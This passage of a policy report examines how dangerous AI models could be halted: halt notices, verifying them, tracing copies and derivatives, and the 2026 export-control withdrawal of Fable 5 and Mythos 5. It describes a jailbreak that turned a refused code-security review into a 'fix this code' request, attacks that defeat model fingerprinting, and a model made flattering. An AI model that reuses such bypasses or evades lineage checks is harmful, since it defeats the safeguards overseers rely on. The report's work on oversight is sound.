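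The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention such a centre. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Its staff collect and check reports of software flaws, many of which researchers now find with AI. They also remove duplicate reports and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as mainly a way to coordinate repairs, with no power to order companies to make them.

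Gold Eagle therefore deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, and section 2(d) does not mention dangers in the AI models themselves. Section 3 of the order directed agencies to test models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An agency could learn of a dangerous capability through these measures, but the order does not set up a system to warn everyone who runs a model after its release.

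If the government extended Gold Eagle to dangerous models, it would face the clearinghouse's existing problems. Reports go through a platform at Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC, and Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts to handle them. Reports could wait weeks or months. She also called a central store of unrepaired flaws a "juicy target" for hackers.

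Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, points out that no public rule says who may delay telling a vendor about a flaw so that intelligence agencies or the military can use it first. Schlangen wants Congress to make immediate notification the default and to send any request for delay through an existing government review. A dangerous AI capability would create the same temptation to delay, because an agency that found a model useful for breaking into foreign networks might prefer that nobody else hear about it for a while.

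Companies also want legal protection before they share information. A 2015 law shields those that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to look for other protection, such as contracts, in case the law lapsed. Even while in force, the law would probably not protect a developer that warned its rivals that a model could design a pathogen, because it covers cyber threats.

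### Why a halt is harder to prepare in secret

An embargo on a software flaw gives vendors time to write a patch, and customers then install it and carry on working. In a halt there may be no patch, and the recipient of the warning gives up the product, perhaps for good. The recipient therefore has much more reason to question the warning or delay acting on it.

The secrecy also has no natural end date. Operators can use the time to find their copies and arrange a replacement, but the dangerous model keeps running while they do. In the earlier invented example, operators with 90% of use stopped 4 hours after a public call and the rest never did, for a total of 75.6 share-hours over 30 days. If the same decision had instead led to a 24-hour embargo, after which the cooperative operators all stopped at once, the total would have been 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 720 = 93.6 share-hours. The embargo would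 make up the difference only if it also led holdouts with about 2.6% of use to stop when it ended.

Judged only by exposure, then, a long embargo often does more harm than good. It makes more sense if publicity would greatly increase the danger, for example by prompting thousands of people to download the model. A developer that holds the only copies has little reason to wait unless a sudden stop would hurt users.

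The warning may also reveal the danger. Kaminsky's patch concealed his method of attack, and other researchers needed almost two weeks to work it out. But someone who learns that an open-weight model can break into hospital networks only has to download it and ask. Withholding the reason helps only a little, because people told to delete a particular model are likely to suspect that it can do something alarming. Operators who aren't told why are also less likely to give up a model that their business depends on.

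A software patch can look like routine maintenance, but users notice within minutes when a popular model stops responding. If one host switches it off on Tuesday and another on Thursday, anyone who follows the news has two days to obtain a copy. Hosts and download sites should therefore withdraw the model at the same time, as the DNS vendors did when they released their patches in July 2008. If the news gets out first, they should all withdraw it immediately, even if some are not ready.

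### What a halt notice should contain

A halt notice should be clear enough that an engineer who has never heard of its sender knows exactly what to do and when. The example below is for an invented open-weight model called Heron 2.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | Notice 14, version 1 |
| Sender and authority | Heron's developer and a national AI institute; a request, not a legal order |
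| Models covered | All sizes of Heron 2, with file fingerprints, and any model made from them |
| Action | Stop running and distributing the model; keep usage records |
| Start | Thursday, 14:00 UTC, or at once if the news becomes public |
| Reason | Can break into well-defended networks unaided; confirmed by two laboratories |
| Sharing limit | Only staff needed to carry out the halt, until the start time |
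| Exceptions | Up to 24 more hours where a sudden stop could injure someone |
| Reply | Acknowledge within 2 hours; later report the copies found and the time each stopped |
| Review | Ends after 14 days unless renewed |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. An engineer can compare it with the fingerprint of a file on the company's own server, whatever the file is named. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so it identifies only exact copies, and the notice also has to describe derivatives in words.

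The reason should be specific enough to persuade a manager but leave out the prompts and methods that produced the result. The coordinator can send that evidence separately to the few organisations that need to check it. The sender could set the sharing limit with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams already know. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) explains that TLP:RED restricts a message to its individual recipients, while TLP:CLEAR lets anyone pass it on. The labels depend on trust and cannot stop a recipient from leaking the message.

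An end date protects operators from a false alarm that nobody cancels. It also requires the sender to review the evidence again within two weeks.

### Checking that a notice is genuine

A forged halt notice would be an easy way to shut down a competitor's product or cut off a hospital's software. An email with the right logo doesn't prove that a notice is real, and a recipient who calls the number in a forged email will reach the forger.

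Digital signatures solve much of this problem. The sender keeps one of two linked keys secret and publishes the other. The sender's software uses the secret key to produce a signature for the notice, and the recipient's software checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the notice. Software vendors already publish signed, machine-readable security advisories under a standard called the Common Security Advisory Framework, which a coordinator could adapt for models.

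The insurer's engineer would go through the following steps.

1. Check the signature with a public key that the insurer obtained before the emergency. A key that arrives with the notice proves nothing, because a forger could have made both.
2. Check the number, version and date, in case someone has resent an old notice that was genuine in its day.
3. Confirm the notice through a second channel, such as a telephone number already on file. After the start time, a public list of current notices would do.
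4. Acknowledge the notice and prepare to stop at the stated time.

Anyone who stole the secret key could sign false notices that passed the first check. A coordinator could require signatures from two of three bodies, such as the developer, a national institute and an independent coordinator. A thief would then need to steal two keys, and a halt could still go ahead if one body was unreachable or refused to sign. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery even harder, but a developer could then block a halt of its own model.

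A signature shows who sent a notice, but the notice can still be wrong. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency used the proper system to send a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. A coordinator should have a signed cancellation ready before sending a halt notice.

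## Finding every copy and derivative

An operator that accepts a halt notice as genuine still has to find out whether it runs the model. Organisations worldwide faced the same problem in December 2021, when they had to find out whether they were running a flawed version of Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into thousands of other programs. The flaw was widely reported and the fix was free, but some copies of the flawed version are still running today.

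### The search for Log4j

Log4j records events, such as failed logins, in programs written in Java. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let it look up extra information on other computers while writing a record. An attacker could type a specially worded name into a login box, and Log4j would fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, describes how the Log4j flaw became public in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw by email to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. Apache thought an embargo would be impractical because so many organisations used the component. Its programmers worked on the repair in public, and on 9 December a Chinese security company posted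 on WeChat a partly obscured picture of a working attack. Apache released the repaired version, 2.15.0, the next day.

Researchers then examined Log4j more closely and found more flaws. Apache had to release versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 by the end of the month, so an organisation that updated every copy on 10 December had to update them all three more times.

Apache had no list of users to warn, and many of those users had never chosen Log4j because it came inside other software. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 affected packages, about 8% of those on Maven Central, the main public library of Java components. The count fell to just over 17,000, or 4%, after a correction narrowed the flaw to one part of Log4j. In the original count, Log4j was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies for over 80% of the affected packages, and five levels down for a majority.

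A billing program, for example, might use a reporting tool that uses a database connector that uses Log4j. The billing program's author may never have heard of Log4j, and usually has to wait for a new version of the connector and then a new version of the reporting tool. If a chain had five levels and each added a week's delay, the fix would take five weeks to arrive.

On 17 December, CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021) gave federal civilian agencies until 23 December to list every system that took in data from the internet, check its software against a public catalogue of affected products, and patch, protect or remove whatever was vulnerable. Agencies had to report their findings by 28 December. CISA told them to supplement routine scans with manual searches. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4j, roughly a year's work for 16 people.

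According to the Board, the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. Israel's cyber agency combined scans with a database of systems and with information from internet providers. It also assigned staff to critical infrastructure, and told the Board it had closed the flaw relatively quickly.

### Why many copies stayed unrepaired

Developers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 40 million of those downloads (13%) still had the Log4Shell flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Sonatype later put the year's total of flawed downloads at 42 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) reports that the flawed share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 9% in the United States.

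These figures show that flawed copies are still going into new software four years after the repair. They don't show how many systems are vulnerable, because automated build machines download the same file repeatedly, and three cloud companies account for over 86% of Maven Central's traffic, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026).

Attackers still look for those copies. *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that ran from May to September 2026. The attacker scanned 9.1 million internet addresses and used the Log4j flaw to run commands on at least two servers linked to Ukraine's government data exchange. The flaw was in Graylog, a log management product, so the servers' owners might well have searched their own code and found nothing.

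People could learn from the publicity that the flaw existed, but not which of their products contained it. CISA's order applied only to US civilian agencies, and even they could not patch a purchased product until its vendor released an update. Installing an update could also break a working system. Sonatype blames the remaining downloads on inertia and unclear ownership. A project set up to use an old version will keep downloading it until someone changes the setting, and often nobody is responsible for doing so.

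Leaving the repair incomplete did less damage than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, although many organisations had not collected the data that would reveal one. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer.

A newer case suggests that the search has not become much easier. Java4Shell, a flaw in Java itself, became public on 17 November 2026. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) breaks exposure into four questions: whether Java is present and which version, whether that version contains the flawed code, whether the computer's processor uses that code, and whether outside data can reach it. Scanners usually check only the first one or two. Two days after the flaw became public, Cisco, Red Hat and other vendors were still working on fixes (Kovacs, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors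 Rush Out Advisories*, 2026). An operator searching for a halted model has a simpler task in one respect, because it only has to establish whether the model is present.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components inside a product. An organisation that had a complete list for every program it used could have found Log4j with one search. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that had such lists, and none reported using them to find Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and lacked version details.

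The US government's 2021 guidance called for only a product's top-level components, so a list could comply and still omit a copy of Log4j five levels down. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which calls for all components, including indirect ones, and a hash for each. It also calls for SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, so an operator can tell when to ask the supplier for a component's name.

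CISA said in 2023 that bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cyber agencies from the G7 countries, published detailed guidance for AI. Its list includes each model's name, version, producer, identifier and hash, as well as the earlier model the developer started from and any known derivatives. A supplier without access to the model file should mark the hash as unknown.

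The G7 guidance is voluntary, while parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Some laws and contracts require bills of materials for software. The United States has required them for internet-connected medical devices since 2023, and contractors for Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, will need detailed ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

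The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. But the list only has to cover top-level components, so the maker of the billing program could comply without mentioning Log4j. Manufacturers also don't have to give the list to customers. The Act covers products that companies sell, so it wouldn't require an insurer that downloads a model for its own use to keep a list.

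### What a hash can find

The hash, or fingerprint, in a halt notice matches only exact copies. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and similar files don't get similar hashes. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Suppose a notice gives the hash of Heron 2, the invented open-weight model from the earlier example, and an engineer finds four files on the company's servers. The table shows invented values for three of each file's billions of weights and for the start of its hash.

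| File | Three of its weights | Hash begins | Matches the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 as published | 0.8137, −0.2046, 0.0911 | 7c1e | Yes |
| The same file, renamed "claims-helper" | 0.8137, −0.2046, 0.0911 | 7c1e | Yes |
| Compressed version | 0.8, −0.2, 0.1 | e90b | No |
| Version trained further on insurance letters | 0.8139, −0.2046, 0.0908 | 31fa | No |

All four may be able to do the same harm. Saving the weights in a different file format would also change the hash, even if every number stayed the same.

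The notice could also list the hashes of known derivatives, but users of a popular model publish new ones every day, so the list would soon be out of date. Hashes work better for adapters, small files of adjustments that run alongside the original model, because the original file stays unchanged on the server and its hash still matches.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

To find other derivatives, an engineer needs a test that measures how similar two models are. Researchers also call this fingerprinting, although it works differently from a hash.

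A strong correlation between two models' weights is evidence that one descends from the other or that both descend from a third. Models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with unrelated ones, even if they learned from the same text. A derivative starts from its parent's weights, and further training usually changes each weight only slightly, as in the last row of the table.

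*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. A model's layers consist of units called neurons, and shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, the original order of the neurons in one should match the other no better than a shuffled order does. So the tester compares the suspect with the original model and then with, say, 99 shuffled copies of it. If the models are unrelated, the unshuffled version has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the best match. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair.

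Someone trying to hide a derivative could shuffle its neurons, so the same researchers developed another test that first pairs up neurons by how they respond to the same inputs. It can also identify parts of models, and it showed which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

*AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that compares weights in about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The method made no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, even where a developer had trained the derivative on trillions of additional words and word fragments. With only 90 unrelated pairs tested, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

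A test with a small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when someone runs it on a whole download site. Suppose a site has 2 million models, of which 1,500 descend from the dangerous one, and a test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The test will find 1,275 derivatives but also flag about 20,000 unrelated models, so only 6% of the flagged models will be derivatives. An insurer searching the ten models on its own servers would expect a false alarm only about once in ten searches and could check it by hand.

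Comparing weights requires access to both models' weights. An outsider can instead send the same prompts to both models and count how often they choose the same next word. Unrelated models also agree often, because many sentences have an obvious next word, so the tester needs several unrelated models for comparison. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) applied this test to more than 600 models. The test caught 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were true derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

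The hardest derivative to detect is a new model trained from random starting weights to copy the dangerous model's answers. It may acquire the same skill, but its weights will be unrelated, so comparing weights won't reveal the connection. Comparing answers may reveal it, unless later training has changed the new model's style. If the new model is part of a product, the product's instructions and filters will also change its answers.

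People can also try to defeat these tests. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ten recent methods for proving who developed a model. The attacks got past all ten and left the models almost as useful. A lineage test is therefore much more reliable for an insurer that wants to know which models it has than for an investigator facing someone who is hiding one.

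A positive test result may not settle whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements taken from the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied building its model on another company's. A similar dispute could take up the first days of a halt unless whoever calls it has decided beforehand which test counts and who runs it.

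### Family trees on Hugging Face

Testing would be unnecessary if every derivative came with an accurate record of its parent. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent and specify whether the new model is a further-trained version, an adapter, a merger or a compressed copy, but this information is optional and self-reported.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models on the site. The trees varied widely in size and structure, and some lines of descent were long. Documentation tended to get worse from parent to child, as descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also changed, often in ways that the parent's licence didn't allow, so uploaders were evidently careless even with legally important details.

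One missing parent record can hide a model and everything derived from it. If uploaders correctly name the parent 80% of the time (an invented figure), a model three steps from the original has a complete record 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, and a model five steps away has one 33% of the time. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models on Hugging Face are poorly documented, and tries to fill the gaps by inferring parents from the weights.

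Some records of which model another was built from are wrong. In May 2024 a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, which they presented as their own work built on Meta's Llama 3. It was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, but anyone searching the records for derivatives of MiniCPM that month would have missed it. ModelBest had trained its model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using scans it had not published. Llama3-V could read them too, and it made the same mistakes. The two students apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

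### Models inside products and behind services

Many organisations use models that they never downloaded. A hospital may buy a program that summarises doctors' notes and be told only that it "uses AI". The supplier may have built the program on an open-weight model, or may send the notes to a hosted one. As with Log4j, the hospital depends on the supplier to find out which model the program uses, and the supplier may have to ask its own supplier.

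A hosted service can switch models from one request to the next. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that decides which model answers each request, to choose between a fast model and a slower one. Other companies sell routers that choose among models from many developers, usually to save money. A customer's software may send every request to the same address and use five models in a day. It may also have a backup model that answers only when the main one fails, and nobody will notice the backup until the main model stops, as it might during a halt.

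The model name a service lists may also be a poor guide to what it runs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers, which customers could not have known from the name. Compression could explain such a difference, so it doesn't prove that a host had substituted another model.

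A bill of materials is harder to maintain for services that change this often. CISA and its partners warn that sending customers a new one after every change could overwhelm both sides, and suggest that customers' software could retrieve the current list automatically. The G7 list includes the outside services a system uses and the data that flows between its parts, which should reveal a router if the supplier completes it properly. To carry out a halt, the customer needs a list of every model the router is allowed to use, including backups, and a log of which model answered each request.

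### A record that answers within an hour

A deployer could answer the question "do we run this?" without the whole G7 list by keeping one short entry for each place where it uses a model. The example below is for the insurer from the earlier sections, which installed a small software firm's compressed version of an open-weight model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use and location | Website chat window; server 3 in the basement |
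| Model, version and producer | Claims Helper 1.2, from the software firm |
| File hash | All 64 characters, and the method used |
| Ancestors | Compressed from Heron 2; producer's statement, confirmed by comparing weights |
| Other models it may use | A hosted backup, through the cloud company |
| Supplier's emergency contact | A telephone number that someone answers at night |
| Who can switch it off | The engineer on duty, and a deputy |
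| Last checked | 2 November 2026 |

The ancestors entry matters most, because without it a search for "Heron 2" would miss a derivative called Claims Helper. The deployer should trace the file's ancestry back to the original model when it installs the file, since the software firm may have closed by the time a notice arrives. It should also record how it established the ancestry, because a producer's statement is weaker evidence than a comparison of weights.

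When a notice arrives, an engineer searches the records for the model's hash, name and ancestors, which takes a few minutes. The engineer then marks each use of AI as affected, unaffected or unknown. Staff spend the rest of the hour calling the suppliers of the unknowns. A hospital with 400 AI products and good records for 95% of them would have 20 suppliers to call. At ten minutes a call, four people could finish in 50 minutes, provided that the suppliers answered and had records of their own. With good records for only half the products, the same four people would need more than eight hours.

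The deployer also has to look for models that staff installed without telling anyone. Weights usually take up several gigabytes and come in a few common file formats, so a program can search the organisation's disks for them every week and compare the results with the records. That search won't cover employees' own laptops or chatbot accounts that departments pay for by credit card. Expense claims and network logs may reveal some of these, but checking them takes more than an hour, so the deployer has to do it before a notice arrives.

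## Withdrawing a model that runs on company servers

An operator that has found a halted model still has to stop it, which is easiest when the model is hosted.

### How a host switches a model off

The insurer's software sends each question to the host with an access key and the name of a model. A server called a gateway checks the key, looks up the name in a list of available models, and passes the question to a machine that has the model's weights in memory. To halt a model, the host usually has to remove its name from that list, which cuts off every customer from that model. Cancelling the insurer's key would cut off only the insurer, but from every model on its account.

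The gateway then answers requests for the model with an error. The code may be 404 ("not found"), which a customer may also get by misspelling a model's name, or 410 ("gone"), from which an engineer can see that someone removed the model on purpose. LLM Gateway, which resells access to AI models, chose 410 when it dropped Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter with its supplier. It also set its router to skip the model so customers' software wouldn't pick it as a backup.

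The host also has to decide whether to let its machines finish the answers they are writing, which usually takes seconds or minutes, or cut them off. An AI agent that works for hours sends a new request for each step, so it will stop partway through its task either way. If the agent was moving customer records between two databases, someone has to find out which records it had moved.

When a model is withdrawn, some hosts send its requests to another model instead of returning an error. This keeps a customer's product working, such as an insurer's chat window, but the customer may not notice that a weaker model is now writing the answers. The replacement also has to fall outside the halted class. An earlier version of the same model may well have the same flaw, even though it is the obvious choice.

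After a shutdown, the developer should normally keep a guarded copy of the weights so that investigators can reproduce the problem. Logs of prompts and answers also matter because they may show whether anyone has already exploited the danger. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. Many hosts delete logs on a schedule. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so a longer investigation would start to lose the earliest records unless someone suspended the deletion.

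### Milder steps than a shutdown

A host can also restrict a model without withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible restrictions into five groups.

| Type of step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model |
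| Limits on capability | Filter out dangerous answers, or stop customers from training the model further |
| Limits on purpose | Ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web and using other software |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine these steps and set some of them to start automatically. In one hypothetical scenario, people use agents built on a model to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. The cap stops the agents from running continuously but does not affect ambulance dispatchers.

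A list of approved customers can also be a weakness. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a hosted model's filters, and the hosted model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The hosted model's developer decides against keeping approved customers connected because the attackers could break into their accounts. It removes all access and moves safety-critical customers to weaker models or human staff.

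A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers come to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers write the possible restrictions into contracts and agree on fallbacks with customers before an emergency. Their scheme covers only hosted models.

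OpenAI tried a milder fix before withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and had seen by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI was trying to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

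OpenAI could have acted sooner, since some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

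Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, tested Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who criticised the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, read the resulting paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several more steps, partly by hand, to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

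Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on Thursday, according to press reports gathered in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Officials and Anthropic then held several calls. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

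The formal directive, an export control order, reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to identify American users, so it cut off everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

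Outage-tracking sites saved the notices that followed. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the one from Amazon's cloud service. Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded when the model stopped working for him. The table converts all times to Eastern Time.

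| Time on 12 June | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the directive | – |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic posts a notice of suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01pm | Fable 5 still works for Willison | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26pm | Amazon posts its notice | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59pm | Willison's requests start to fail | 4 h 38 min |

A model can remain available after its developer announces that it has suspended access. Fable 5 was still answering Willison 11 minutes after Anthropic's announcement, and his connection lasted for more than an hour after it. Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, but this doesn't establish when Amazon's own machines stopped running the model. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later than Willison did.

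Companies further down the supply chain took longer to explain what had happened. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes customers' requests on to AI models, announced at 4:25am on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). By then, the model had probably been unavailable to Netlify's customers for hours.

### What customers lost

Willison's requests returned a 404 error message that suggested using Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8. The State of AI reports that sessions in progress failed, new requests went to a weaker model, and paying companies lost access at the same time as free users. Claude Marketplaces adds that new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while programs connected directly to Fable 5 received errors. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, and apologised for the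 disruption. Its customers could still use other Claude models.

The extra traffic may have overloaded the replacement model, Opus 4.8. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on it at 10:03pm, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also had errors earlier that week, so the timing could be a coincidence, but a host planning a halt should check that its fallback has enough machines to take over.

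According to CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that UK hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. A hospital three days into a pilot can presumably return to whatever it used before. If Fable 5 had been on sale for a year, some customers would have had no earlier system to return to.

Politicians in Britain and France took the withdrawal as a reason to build or buy AI that the United States couldn't switch off. If they succeed, the next halt will have to involve more developers and governments.

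### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted an official who blamed the company's "recklessness". It also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. Officials said they saw no need to act against other companies' models because none had reached that level. Semafor reported that some in the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but it could not establish what evidence supported this.

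Leaving the model running over the weekend would have been reckless if the safeguards had failed that badly, but Anthropic denied that they had. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear process set out in law.

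Anthropic later repeated the tests on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can check it because the other models are available. Moussouris's description of the paper also fits a narrow technique much better than a complete failure of the safeguards.

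Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that on Sunday 14 June more than 100 security experts and company leaders sent a letter asking the government to lift the order, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. They argued that defenders needed such models to fix flaws in old and new code before attackers found them. They also wanted public rule-making and "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). Moussouris, who signed the letter, thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, because a model that cannot repair flawed code is of little use to defenders.

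### The return, and what took the time

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day with the new classifier, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot that evening, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026). Customers of the large cloud companies regained access soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which also describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) puts the suspension at 19 days, the longest incident on Anthropic's status page in a year.

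The settlement used two of the milder steps, an approved list and a filter. If both had been ready on 12 June, the government might have accepted them instead of a shutdown. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former head of US export administration, who welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

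Switching the model off was the quickest part of the affair. If everyone lost access when Willison did, use after the directive was equivalent to about 4.6 hours of normal use. Before the directive, normal use had continued for 17 to 41 hours after Jassy's warning, depending on when on Thursday he gave it. A faster decision could therefore have prevented more use than a faster shutdown.

The case is a poor guide to how quickly several developers could stop a class of models. Anthropic controlled the weights, and its cloud partners had strong reasons to comply. Nobody had to trace derivative models or persuade a rival to give up revenue. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the two models. Anthropic was also obeying a government order. A developer that received only a request from a competitor or a research institute might have delayed while it disputed the evidence.

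### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

Website certificates show what can happen when customers have time to object. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates and can revoke them, after which browsers should stop accepting them. An authority can revoke a certificate from its own computers, much as an AI developer can disable a hosted model.

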